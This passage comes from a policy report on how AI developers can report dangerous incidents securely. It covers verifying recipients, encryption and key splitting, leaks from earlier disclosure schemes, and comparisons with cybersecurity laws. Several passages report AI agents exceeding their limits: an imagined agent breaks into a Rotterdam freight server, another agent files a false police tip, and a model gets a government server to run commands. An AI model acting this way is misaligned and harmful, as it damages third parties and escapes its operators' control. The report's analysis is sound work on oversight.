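A company should start verifying recipients well before an incident. It can begin with the statute or official instrument that names the recipient, then find the agency's website through a government directory and copy the contact details from there. Search results and law firm newsletters are poor sources because they may give an old address. Two employees should independently check each agency's details and record the date, then repeat the check every few months and whenever the agency changes its name, leadership or parent department.

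Recipients could make these checks easier with a security.txt file, which CISA and four allied agencies recommended to software vendors in July 2026. This is a text file in a standard place on an organisation's website that lists whom to contact about a security problem. The standard requires an expiry date and allows the owner to add an encryption key and sign the file. If recipients of AI risk disclosures published one, a company could check the expiry date to see whether the owner had stopped maintaining the address. CISA also advises organisations to publish their instructions in several prominent places, because some people won't look for the file.

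Government domains rule out many impostors. CISA, which runs .gov, verifies that applicants are American public bodies. A browser's padlock is much weaker evidence because it shows only that the connection is encrypted and the site's certificate matches its address. A criminal can get a valid certificate for a look-alike address within minutes. Email systems can also check whether a message came from the domain in its sender address, which catches forged addresses but not messages sent from a hijacked account.

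Encryption helps only if the company has the right key. In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps the matching key that opens it secret. If the company locks its report with an impostor's key, the impostor can read it. To avoid this, the company compares the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key, with one that the agency reads out over the telephone. The company can then encrypt a random phrase with the key and ask for a signed reply that repeats it. Only someone who holds the agency's secret keys can produce that reply.

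The company must take the telephone number from its own records, because a number in a suspicious email could lead to someone posing as the AI Office. Staff who receive an unexpected call should hang up, dial the agency's published switchboard and ask for the official by name. If the switchboard cannot connect them, a colleague in the same unit can confirm that the official works there and handles AI reports.

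An acknowledgement should include a case number, the date and time, and the name of the person responsible. CISA's portal accepts reports from people who don't sign in, but those who sign in with a government login and a work email address can track a report and follow up with the agency. An impostor can invent a case number, so the company should call the recipient's known phone number, quote the case number and ask the official to find the case.

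These steps confirm that the company is dealing with the right office, but some employees there may not be authorised to see a particular file. The head of the unit should therefore send a signed message naming the people who may read the technical material. For classified information, the company's security officer asks the official's agency to confirm the official's clearance, because officials cannot vouch for themselves. The official must also need the information for their work. A small developer with no cleared employees should ask the agency how to hand over the material before anyone writes it down.

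### How response teams and financial intelligence units vet each other

A company would have to repeat all these steps for every country where its agents might cause damage. Cybersecurity response teams faced the same problem and partly solved it by vouching for each other. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, was founded in 1990 and now has hundreds of members. Two members must sponsor an applicant, and a sponsor visits the team to see how it handles incidents and protects information. FIRST's board then decides whether to admit the team.

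In Europe, the Trusted Introducer service keeps a directory of response teams with several levels of assurance. Listed teams have the support of teams already in the scheme. Accredited teams also provide a standard description of their work, contact details and encryption keys, and keep this information up to date. Certified teams have gone through an outside assessment of their organisation, staff, tools and procedures. Anyone can consult the public part of the directory, so a developer in California that needed to warn a hospital in Portugal could find a suitable Portuguese team and ask it to confirm the hospital's technical contact.

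The Egmont Group does something similar for financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive reports of suspicious transactions from banks. Existing members sponsor a candidate and visit it to check whether it is the country's national centre for these reports, whether the law gives it the necessary powers, and whether it can operate independently and keep information confidential. The heads of the member units then decide whether to admit it. Members exchange information over a private encrypted network, so an impostor would need to break into the network rather than just imitate an address.

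Egmont can also suspend members after admitting them. In 2017 it suspended Nigeria's unit over concerns about how well it protected confidential information and whether it was independent of the country's anti-corruption agency. Egmont lifted the suspension in 2018, after Nigeria passed a law making the unit an independent body. The ability to remove members makes a published membership list much more useful to a bank or a foreign government.

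No directory of verified recipients exists for AI risk disclosures. The national AI safety institutes already cooperate internationally and could start one. Two members would visit each new recipient, check the law that authorises it and publish its public keys. The directory would also need to include regulators and emergency offices, which several laws name as recipients. There is a precedent in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, under which states already name contact points.

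Accreditation would show that an office is genuine and met a minimum standard when it was visited, but a company would still need to verify the individual who asked for a dangerous test result. Sponsors may also be reluctant to criticise an ally, particularly if they depend on it for access to models.

### From discovery to acknowledgement

An imaginary developer in Paris has a model on the EU market that is above the compute threshold. On the morning of Wednesday 3 February 2027, its staff find that an agent broke into a freight company's server in Rotterdam overnight, using a previously unknown flaw in software that many warehouses run. The developer decides to report the break-in to the AI Office as a serious incident.

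| Time | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 09.10 | Staff find the break-in in the logs |
| 09.20 | They stop the agent and preserve its logs |
| 09.30 | The duty officer opens the contact list and confirms that the Commission still tells providers to use EU SEND |
| 09.40 | A colleague telephones the freight company on its published number |
| 09.50 | The duty officer sends a short notice through EU SEND |
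| 10.00 | The duty officer calls a contact at the AI Office on a number they exchanged at an earlier meeting |
| 10.30 | The contact finds the notice, repeats the developer's reference number and names two colleagues to read the details |
| 11.15 | The head of the unit confirms both names in a signed message, and the developer checks their keys by telephone |
| 12.30 | The developer sends the full annex, encrypted for those two people |
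| 16.00 | The AI Office sends a dated acknowledgement |

The short notice, sent 40 minutes after discovery, might read:

> This is our first notice of a serious incident, reference 2027-014. It involves the model in our October compute notice. During a test, an agent gained unauthorised access to a company's server in the Netherlands. We stopped it at 09.20 today and are telling the company. Other organisations may have the same weakness. We will send details once we have agreed who should receive them. Please confirm receipt by calling our duty officer on the number you have on file.

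The notice leaves out the names of the freight company and the software, the nature of the flaw, and the agent's methods. An impostor who received it would learn that the developer had had an incident, but not how to repeat the attack. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was riskier. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the email was sent while the portal was still online and outlined how the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password.

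The annex would contain the flaw, the logs, the agent's instructions and reasoning, and what the developer knows about other possible victims. The developer should ask the two readers how they want to receive any malicious code, since the platform's security checks might block it. The developer should also keep a checksum of every file so it can later prove what it sent.

The freight company also needs to verify the caller. A stranger has telephoned to say that an AI system broke into its server and that it should disconnect the machine, which sounds like a common kind of fraud. The developer's employee should invite the company to call back through the developer's public switchboard, or to ask the Dutch national cybersecurity team to confirm the story. The two technical teams should discuss the flaw only after this check.

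If nobody at the AI Office has confirmed the notice by 11 am, the duty officer should try another contact and record each attempt. The guide from CISA and its allies suggests that software vendors acknowledge reports within two or three business days. That would be far too slow here, because a report sent on a Friday evening could wait until Wednesday. Both sides also need a duty contact. Australia's signals intelligence agency approached OpenAI's local team on 16 September 2026, but the call it helped arrange with the company's security staff in San Francisco was not due until the following week.

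Companies can find these problems earlier by running drills. The federal guidance advises developers to do this and to maintain channels for incoming reports, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A useful drill would include sending each recipient a harmless test message, agreed in advance, and measuring how long a person took to answer it. EU providers have a good opportunity to arrange this because the Commission expects them to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff.

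### How much checking is worth the delay?

Verifying a recipient is worthwhile when the chance that the recipient is wrong, multiplied by the harm a leak would cause, exceeds the harm from the delay. For example, if a company thinks that one contact in 1,000 is wrong and that a leak would do as much damage as 1,000 hours of delay, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than an hour.

A leak of the short notice would do little damage, so a few minutes confirming the published address is enough. The annex could help someone attack every warehouse that runs the software, which justifies a delay of several hours to verify the recipient if the notice has already gone out. Sending the message in two parts lets a company report early, as OpenAI now promises to do, without sending an exploit to an unverified inbox.

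If the agent is still active or attackers are already using the flaw, the people who can stop the harm need technical details at once, so the company should accept a weaker check, such as one call to a published number. It can still limit what it sends. The freight company needs to know which server to disconnect and which service to block, but not the agent's full transcript.

The developer also has an incentive to exaggerate how hard it is to check a recipient, because verification is a respectable excuse for delay. A lawmaker could remove that excuse by counting the deadline for the short notice from discovery and allowing extra time only for the annex.

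### When a chip sends the report

Future AI hardware might report on training runs without any employee writing a notice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips and related components that could give governments or auditors verifiable information about a training run, such as the compute used, the training data or methods, the cluster's arrangement and the chips' location. The paper came out of a workshop in August 2024. Many of the mechanisms it describes still need research.

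A chip encrypts its report with whatever public key its maker or an update has installed, and it cannot check who holds the secret key needed to read it. The chip signs the report with a separate key stored inside it, so the reader can check that the report came from that chip. If someone replaced the recipient's public key, a stranger could read the reports while the chip kept working normally. The owner would see only encrypted data that looked much the same as before.

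Several bodies could hold the secret key. A chip maker already has ways of updating its products, but it has commercial ties to the developers that would be reporting. A government agency has a clearer public mandate, but chip owners might fear surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues warn that poorly designed mechanisms could expose trade secrets or help governments monitor legitimate activity. One safeguard would be to let owners read every report about their own chips, so they could see whether the chips were sending more than the law required.

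Whichever body holds the key should keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it. At least two employees should have to approve any use of the key. This rule protects against one dishonest employee but not against an order from the head of the agency.

#### Replacing the key

A key that lasts as long as the chip would be dangerous, because one theft would expose every report the chip ever sent. A safer design gives the chip a permanent public "root" key and uses the secret root key, stored offline, only to approve temporary reading keys. Each replacement would work as follows:

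1. The recipient creates a new reading key and gives it a serial number, a start date and an expiry date.
2. The holders of the root key verify the request in person and sign the new public key.
3. The chip checks the signature and accepts the key only if its serial number is higher than the last one.
4. The chip uses the new key from the start date, while the recipient keeps the old one for reports still on their way.
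5. The recipient destroys the old secret key after it has read those reports and stored any it needs under a different key.

The serial number stops an attacker from reinstalling an old key that has leaked. For this, the chip needs a counter that can only go up. It also needs a reliable clock to enforce the dates. O'Gara and colleagues list both among the components that such mechanisms could use. The chip's owner physically holds the chip and might tamper with either component, so the designers also need strong protection against physical attack, possibly by a state.

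Governments also change who should receive reports. Chips with a permanent Commerce Department key would have kept sending compute notices to an office that was no longer responsible for receiving them after President Trump revoked Biden's order. The root key therefore needs a legal owner and a rule on who takes it over. The chips should also stop sending reports if nobody has renewed the reading key by its expiry date.

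#### Splitting the key

Governments could split the secret key among three bodies so that any two can read a report together, but none can read it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method for this in 1979, based on the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7. The person who sets up the system draws the line y = 7 + 4x, where 4 is a random choice, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two holders can recover the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A holder with only the point (1, 11) cannot work out the secret, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with only one point.

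The advantage depends on how often holders are compromised or unavailable. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share to an attacker over some period, the chance that an attacker gets at least the two shares it needs is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a report arrives, the chance that the report can't be read because at least two are unavailable is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

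| Who can read a report | Attacker can read it | Nobody can read it in time |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three bodies | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three bodies | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| All three bodies together | 0.01% | 27.1% |

A two-out-of-three split is the only one in the table that improves on a single holder in both columns. It also still works if one share is lost or one agency is abolished. But a failure rate of 2.8% would be too high for urgent warnings, so a developer would have to report incidents by other means even if its chips sent compute notices automatically.

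Shamir's method also exposes the whole key to whoever controls the computer on which the two holders combine their shares. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder use its share to do part of the decryption separately, so the full key never exists in one place. The holders still have to check that they are both being asked to open the same legitimate report.

#### Why the holders may fail together

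The calculation assumes that the holders fail independently, but three agencies might buy the same security module, use the same cloud provider or hire the same contractor. Suppose a flaw in shared equipment has a 1% chance of exposing all three shares at once, and each holder's total risk is still 5%. The chance that an attacker can read the reports then rises from 0.73% to about 1.5%.

Holders can also become unavailable at the same time. Three American federal agencies could all lose staff during a government shutdown, and three European ones could all close on the same public holiday. A shared duty rota would help with holidays but would create a new dependency between the holders.

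Political pressure is harder to guard against. CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so if each held a share, one cabinet secretary could order both to open a report. Making the NSA the third holder would not help much, because the president can direct all three agencies. To prevent a government from reading reports by itself, at least two of the three holders would have to be outside its chain of command. These could be an independent auditor and an allied country's institute, but then the US government could not open an American company's report if both refused.

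## What can go wrong after the right body has the report?

Even if a company sends its report to the right office, hackers can steal it, a trusted partner can leak it, or officials can use it for something else. AI reporting duties are too new for anyone to know how often this happens, so the best evidence comes from older systems for reporting dangerous chemicals and software flaws.

### Theft from the recipient

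Until July 2023, an anti-terrorism programme required American companies that stored large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals to report them through CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, a first survey recorded each site's address, chemicals and storage methods. High-risk sites also had to send an assessment of their own weaknesses and a security plan, which might describe fences, locks, alarms and cyber defences. They submitted the names and dates of birth of people seeking access to restricted areas, so that CISA could check them for links to terrorism.

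Between 23 and 26 January 2024, hackers broke into the tool's remote-access device, made by Ivanti. They installed a web shell, a program for running commands on a machine remotely, and used it several times over two days. On 19 January, CISA had ordered federal agencies to secure such devices, and its director later said the agency had quickly followed its own order. CISA learned of the break-in from a security researcher and a supplier.

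CISA said publicly that all the data was encrypted, that the hackers' type of access could not have revealed the keys, and that it had found no evidence that anyone had taken data. But in April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that the system was antiquated and gave investigators limited visibility, so CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Senator Charles Grassley (2025) attached the department's account to a letter to CISA. CISA had also found copies of the encryption keys inside the same environment, although it maintained that the design would have hidden them. The tool held personal data on 506,191 people. CISA had not identified the hackers, but their methods matched those in its earlier warnings about state-sponsored groups.

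CISA (2024) did not write to the facilities until 20 June, 146 days after it learned of the break-in. The Record had reported it in March. Homeland Security classified the breach as a major incident on 25 March and told Congress four days later. That was within the seven-day deadline for telling Congress, because the deadline ran from the classification. A law on AI reports could avoid such delays by counting the recipient's deadline from the day it discovers a breach, and by requiring it to notify the companies as well as legislators.

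Much of the data did not need to be there. The chemical security programme had expired six months before the January 2024 intrusion, according to Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App*. By then the files were more useful to a potential thief than for chemical security, though CISA may have kept them in case Congress revived the programme.

### Leaks by authorised recipients

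The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so that they can protect their customers sooner. In March 2012, code for attacking a newly fixed Windows flaw appeared online. In *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012), Microsoft said it had given members details before the fix, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The researcher who found the flaw had submitted his work to the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that collects such reports, and the initiative denied leaking it. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's own response centre.

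Two months later, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese member, had breached its agreement and that Microsoft had removed it. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*, Microsoft did not say how it had traced the leak or what DPTech had done. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether DPTech released the code deliberately or failed to protect it.

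The 2025 case rests on weaker evidence. On 22 July, Microsoft said that two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China had exploited flaws in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents. A brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an advocacy think tank with a hard line on China, says Microsoft had told members about the exact flaw three times between 24 June and 7 July (FDD, 2025). The timing is consistent with a leak, but the hackers could also have found the flaw independently. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), Microsoft curtailed Chinese companies' access after investigating whether a leak had led to the attacks, but Bloomberg did not report that the investigation had found one.

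| Case | What Microsoft established or announced | What remains suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Windows flaw, 2012 | DPTech breached its agreement, and Microsoft removed it | How Microsoft traced the leak, and whether it was deliberate |
| Exchange email servers, 2021 | No public finding against a member | Microsoft reportedly suspected that a Chinese group had used MAPP to learn of the flaws, according to FDD |
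| SharePoint, 2025 | Three groups based in China exploited the flaws | Whether any member passed on the details |

Microsoft based the new restrictions on the law that binds each member, so it did not need proof to justify them. They cover members in countries where companies must report flaws to their governments. According to Windows Central, these members now receive a general written description instead of working attack code, and they get it when the fix comes out. About a dozen Chinese companies belong to the programme, and their customers lose the head start it was meant to give them.

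The Chinese embassy in Washington denied any link between China and the SharePoint attacks. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, called cyberattacks a common threat, according to *China rejects baseless accusations of links to Microsoft SharePoint attack* (2025), a report by the Chinese state television network CGTN.

### Use for another purpose

The law behind Microsoft's decision took effect in September 2021. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of finding them. They must also fix the flaws and tell users how to protect themselves, according to the law firm Garrigues. Researchers may not publish attack code, or details of a flaw before there is a fix unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, describes the 48-hour requirement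 as current.

An engineer's safety report can reach people whose job is to break into foreign systems. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, uses official rules, websites and membership lists to trace where the reports can go. The ministry must share them with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and distributes entries to technical partners, including the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor connected to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

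Evidence that they use the reports is less direct. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) asserts that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft was more cautious, writing in 2022 that a rise in Chinese attacks using previously unknown flaws "likely reflects" the new rule. Cary and Del Rosso note that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

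Their own figures suggest that reports are not reaching everyone who could fix the problems. One public section of CNCERT/CC's database, on industrial control systems, listed a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had passed the reports to manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared there once the fixes came out. At least one foreign company that submitted its own flaws also said it received no reports in return. Neither finding shows that hackers used the missing flaws. Cary and Del Rosso also could not see inside the ministry's database, which is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number.

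The Log4j case is the best-known test of the rule, but a poor one. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component in thousands of programs, to the American foundation that maintains it. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, found no evidence that Chinese hackers had exploited the flaw before it became public on 9 December. But the Chinese government told the board that Alibaba did not notify the ministry until 13 December. If that is right, the ministry could not have misused Alibaba's report before the flaw became public.

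CBS News cites a Reuters report that China penalised Alibaba for not telling the ministry sooner. When the board asked about this, an attaché at the Chinese embassy gave a statement on the ministry's behalf that did not answer the question. The board feared that such a penalty would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to the people who can fix them. It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rule. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* relays a South China Morning Post report that the rule only "encourages" companies to report flaws in other firms' software, but Cary and Del Rosso think it probably requires this. China's Foreign Ministry did not respond to a reporter's question about Microsoft's accusation, according to The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements*.

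The Chinese system probably also has defensive benefits. Cary and Del Rosso think that security companies that can read all the reports can block attacks before a fix exists, which American companies often cannot do. An honest recipient would want the same central collection of flaws, so the safeguards have to control who else can read it and what they may do with it.

### Safeguards on storage, use and onward sharing

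A limit on use is a legal rule about what officials may do with a report, such as the "limited-use" protection against penalties proposed in Australia. Another limit would stop an intelligence agency from using a reported flaw to attack someone. According to *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the security company Recorded Future, the US procedure for deciding whether the government should disclose a flaw or keep it secret generally favours disclosure. But a company that reports a flaw wants it fixed, so a statute could keep such reports out of that procedure and require the recipient to tell the software's maker immediately. The limit should also apply to every later recipient, because in China reports reach the intelligence service through an emergency centre with a defensive role.

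Hackers can still steal a report that the law protects from disclosure. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which stops journalists and competitors from getting them that way. Article 78 of the EU AI Act goes further and requires authorities to keep information confidential.

For everyday sharing, security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on a document. FIRST, the international forum of response teams, maintains the current version:

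| Label | Who may see the document |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels prevent misunderstandings, such as an official forwarding an email to a mailing list, but they have no legal force on their own. MAPP leaked even though it had a binding contract. A label also cannot override a law that compels the reader to share the report with their own government, so recipients should check for such laws before sharing reports abroad.

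Each additional reader adds risk, even if all of them are trustworthy. If a report goes to 20 offices and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With three offices it is about 3%. Senders can make leaks easier to trace by marking each copy differently. In 2012, Microsoft's markers showed that the material came from Microsoft, but a separate marker for each member would have shown which one leaked it.

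Access logs record who opened which file and when. With good logs, CISA might have been able to tell the chemical facilities whether anyone had read their security plans. The recipient should store the logs on a separate system, because an intruder who controls a server can often erase its records. Someone outside the office should also review them, because an employee copying files for a foreign government will look like any other authorised reader in the logs.

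Data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only what the recipient needs, can make it harder to warn people after a breach. CISA was not authorised to collect contact details for the people it vetted, which kept half a million addresses away from the hackers. But it also meant that CISA could not warn those people about the breach and had to ask the facilities to do it voluntarily. A law could ensure that people are warned without the recipient holding their addresses by requiring the company that has them to pass on any warning.

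Deleting reports is harder for a regulator than for a coordinator, because the regulator may later need a report as evidence that a company lied. The regulator can return the sensitive file to the company and keep only a checksum. The company would have a legal duty to preserve the original, and the regulator could demand it back and use the checksum to confirm that it was unchanged. This would fail if a company claimed to have lost the file, so the penalty for losing one would have to be as severe as the penalty for a false report.

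Someone outside the receiving agency also has to inspect it, because an outsider is more likely to find problems the agency has got used to. CISA assessed the chemical tool's security itself before putting it into operation. The Record's *DHS watchdog rebukes CISA and law enforcement training center* reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found CISA had kept using a "high risk" contractor's training software despite its security problems. Under the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, inspectors general also report to Congress every two years, according to HSToday's *OIG*. That interval is too long for a new office, so an inspection should come before the first AI report and after any reorganisation. American inspectors general work for a president who can dismiss them, so their inspections are less reassuring if the White House is the source of the problem.

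### Applying them to an AI report

The chemical security plans resemble what Biden's executive order asked AI developers to report: who held their model weights and how they protected them. If one recipient had that information about every leading developer, its files would show which was easiest to steal from. The recipient rarely needs to keep that much detail. Each developer could report its general level of security and the name of an outside auditor, and officials could visit to examine the building, the network and the list of staff with access.

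Evidence of a dangerous capability stays dangerous for longer than a report of a software flaw. A software maker can fix the flaw, but nobody can recall the knowledge that a certain series of prompts makes a model design a toxin, especially if the model's weights are public. Deleting the evidence after a few months would be unwise, because specialists may need it to test the next model. The developer can again split its report. Every agency that needs to prepare would learn that the model gives serious help with a toxin, but only a few named specialists would receive the prompts and answers.

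A report may also lead to misuse by the recipient's own government. An intelligence service that learns of a model with exceptional hacking skills may want to use it for attacks. Defenders will want the model too, and the same tests serve both purposes, so a simple ban on "offensive use" would be hard to enforce. Lawmakers could instead require officials outside the intelligence agencies to give written approval before anyone uses a disclosed capability for anything beyond the safety work for which the company reported it.

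For an unpatched flaw, speed and secrecy matter most at the start. In the imaginary case of the agent that broke into a Rotterdam freight company, the software's maker should hear about the flaw no later than the AI Office. Once a fix is available, the AI Office can delete the working attack code, but it should keep a description of the weakness because many organisations install fixes late or never. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

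| Information | Main danger | Suggested label for the details | How long the recipient keeps the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and protection of model weights | Theft by criminals or a foreign state | TLP:RED | It inspects them at the developer and keeps only a summary |
| Method for drawing out a dangerous capability | Copying by an attacker; use by the recipient's own government | TLP:RED, for named specialists | As long as they need it to test new models, with a yearly review |
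| Unpatched flaw in someone's software | Attacks before the fix | TLP:AMBER+STRICT, shared with the software's maker | Attack code until the fix, and a description for longer |

### Secrecy and public summaries

These safeguards make it harder for outsiders to see what companies and agencies are doing. A developer could send a confidential report and let the public believe that its models had behaved well. An agency could ignore the report without anyone knowing. The chemical breach shows this concern is realistic. CISA's public page didn't mention the copied keys or the limited visibility, and the fuller notice to Congress was marked "For Official Use Only". Almost eleven months later, Grassley complained in his letter that CISA had still not given him the results of its forensic analysis.

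Published information can also expose misuse by a recipient. According to Cary and Del Rosso, Recorded Future analysed a Chinese database of flaws in 2017 and concluded that the Ministry of State Security, which runs it, was probably delaying publication of serious flaws while its hackers used them. The analysis was possible because the database published its entries. The monthly reports stopped the same month, and Cary and Del Rosso say the ministry wiped the database's historical data.

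There are good reasons to keep some things private, because technical details help attackers and companies may report fewer near misses if each one becomes a headline. But a public summary can leave out the attack method and, in some cases, the company's name. The Cyber Safety Review Board drew on nearly 80 organisations and individuals for its Log4j review, and it published a detailed account that attributes much of the evidence to unnamed technology companies. It could also tell readers which of its questions the Chinese government had not answered. The board's chairs said companies cooperated partly because they understood that it does not regulate or assign blame.

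California's planned yearly summaries will leave out company names, though readers may guess them because the industry is so small. It would be better to name the developer when an incident affected someone outside the company, once the danger has passed. The victim already knows about the incident, and the public has a strong interest in the developer's name. Near misses can stay anonymous, because officials would probably never hear of many of them without the company's cooperation.

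A useful summary would also cover the recipient's conduct. It could give the number of reports, how long companies took to send them, how long officials took to respond, and how many other bodies received copies. It should disclose any theft or leak from the recipient's files and when the affected companies learned of it. None of this would help an attacker, and such a summary would have shown readers in 2024 that CISA took 146 days to write to the chemical facilities about its breach.

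## How do AI channels compare with incident reporting in cybersecurity, aviation and nuclear safety?

AI companies have had legal duties to report incidents only since August 2025 in the EU and January 2026 in California. Pilots have reported their mistakes to a neutral body since 1976, and since 1986 governments have promised to warn each other about nuclear accidents. The older and newer systems can be compared on seven features: the recipient, the event that triggers a report, the deadline, protection for people who report, onward sharing, a contact point that reporters can verify, and evidence that the system works.

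### Cybersecurity

Most cybersecurity laws require the organisation that suffers an attack to report it, whereas AI laws place that duty on the developer whose model caused the harm. The main American example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of March 2022. It requires organisations in critical sectors to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours.

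Neither duty applies yet, because CISA must first issue a detailed rule. It missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026, according to *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hunton. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October and that the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

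Companies objected to the proposed rule's scope, its cost, and its overlap with other federal reporting requirements. More than 1,200 people took part in CISA's meetings about it in June 2026. An AI law that leaves its definitions to an agency, as Representative Moran's bill does, could face a similar delay.

CISA expects far more reports than any AI recipient would get. It estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply with its reporting rule, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Its 2024 proposal forecast about 210,500 reports by 2033, or some 26,000 a year if reporting had begun in 2026. CISA's new form therefore uses a standard list of attack techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, to help staff connect incidents that look unrelated. An AI recipient would get few enough reports for a specialist to read each one in full.

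#### CIRCIA's bargain with companies

CIRCIA gives companies a strong reason to report. Government agencies generally may not use a company's report to CISA to penalise it, and courts may not admit the report as evidence. If a company stays silent, CISA can subpoena it and may pass what it obtains to prosecutors and regulators. Emil Sayegh, who runs a cybersecurity firm, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) that the subpoena power will make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority".

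CISA must pass reports to other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. A company that has already reported to another agency may not need to report again if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The American state AI laws have no such arrangement.

The proposed rule would also require organisations to keep records of reported incidents for two years. This would help investigators, but not in a case like Anthropic's visa applications, because an organisation has no reason to save logs of an incident it does not know about.

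#### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not require companies to report. It protects them from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address, with each other or the government. It also exempts this sharing from competition law and restricts agencies from using the information to regulate the sender. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

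AI developers could use the act for some incidents. If an agent got past a server's login page, a description of its method would probably count as information about a threat. The false tip that Anthropic's agent sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not count, because it only filled in a public form. Developers that wanted to warn each other about that kind of failure would need a separate exemption from competition law.

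The law's protection has also been unreliable. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, Congress restored it about six weeks later, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Even with protection, companies and agencies may not share much. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general found in 2024 that threat indicators shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% in two years, largely because one major contributor had stopped using it. An information-sharing scheme among a handful of AI developers would depend even more on each member.

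#### The EU's two cyber laws

The NIS2 Directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. An organisation must send its national response team or another designated authority an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. National contact points tell other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, although an authority can still penalise poor security that the report reveals.

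NIS2 also sets a time limit for the recipient to reply, which few AI laws do. The response team should reply to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and offer advice if the organisation asks for it. Services Australia, which took 35 and a half hours to find OpenAI's email, would have missed that limit.

There is little evidence yet of how well NIS2 works, because many governments adopted it late. They had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that had not reported finishing.

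From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They file each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, and it normally reaches ENISA and one national response team at the same time.

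The law also determines which national team receives the report, normally the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base. If the manufacturer has no EU base, the choice depends on the location of its EU representative, then its importers, distributors and users. The company doesn't have to work out whom to tell, and because two bodies hold a copy, it is harder for either to lose or suppress the report.

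In 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that this design would give many government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which intelligence services or hackers might misuse. The final law lets the national team delay sending a report to its counterparts in other countries. In exceptional cases, ENISA receives only a general description at first.

The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability fits AI agents poorly. It requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. If an agent breaks into a server without instructions from anyone, there may be no malicious actor, so the software's manufacturer could argue that it doesn't have to report the flaw. NIS2 avoids this problem because it defines an incident as any event that compromises systems or data, regardless of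 the cause.

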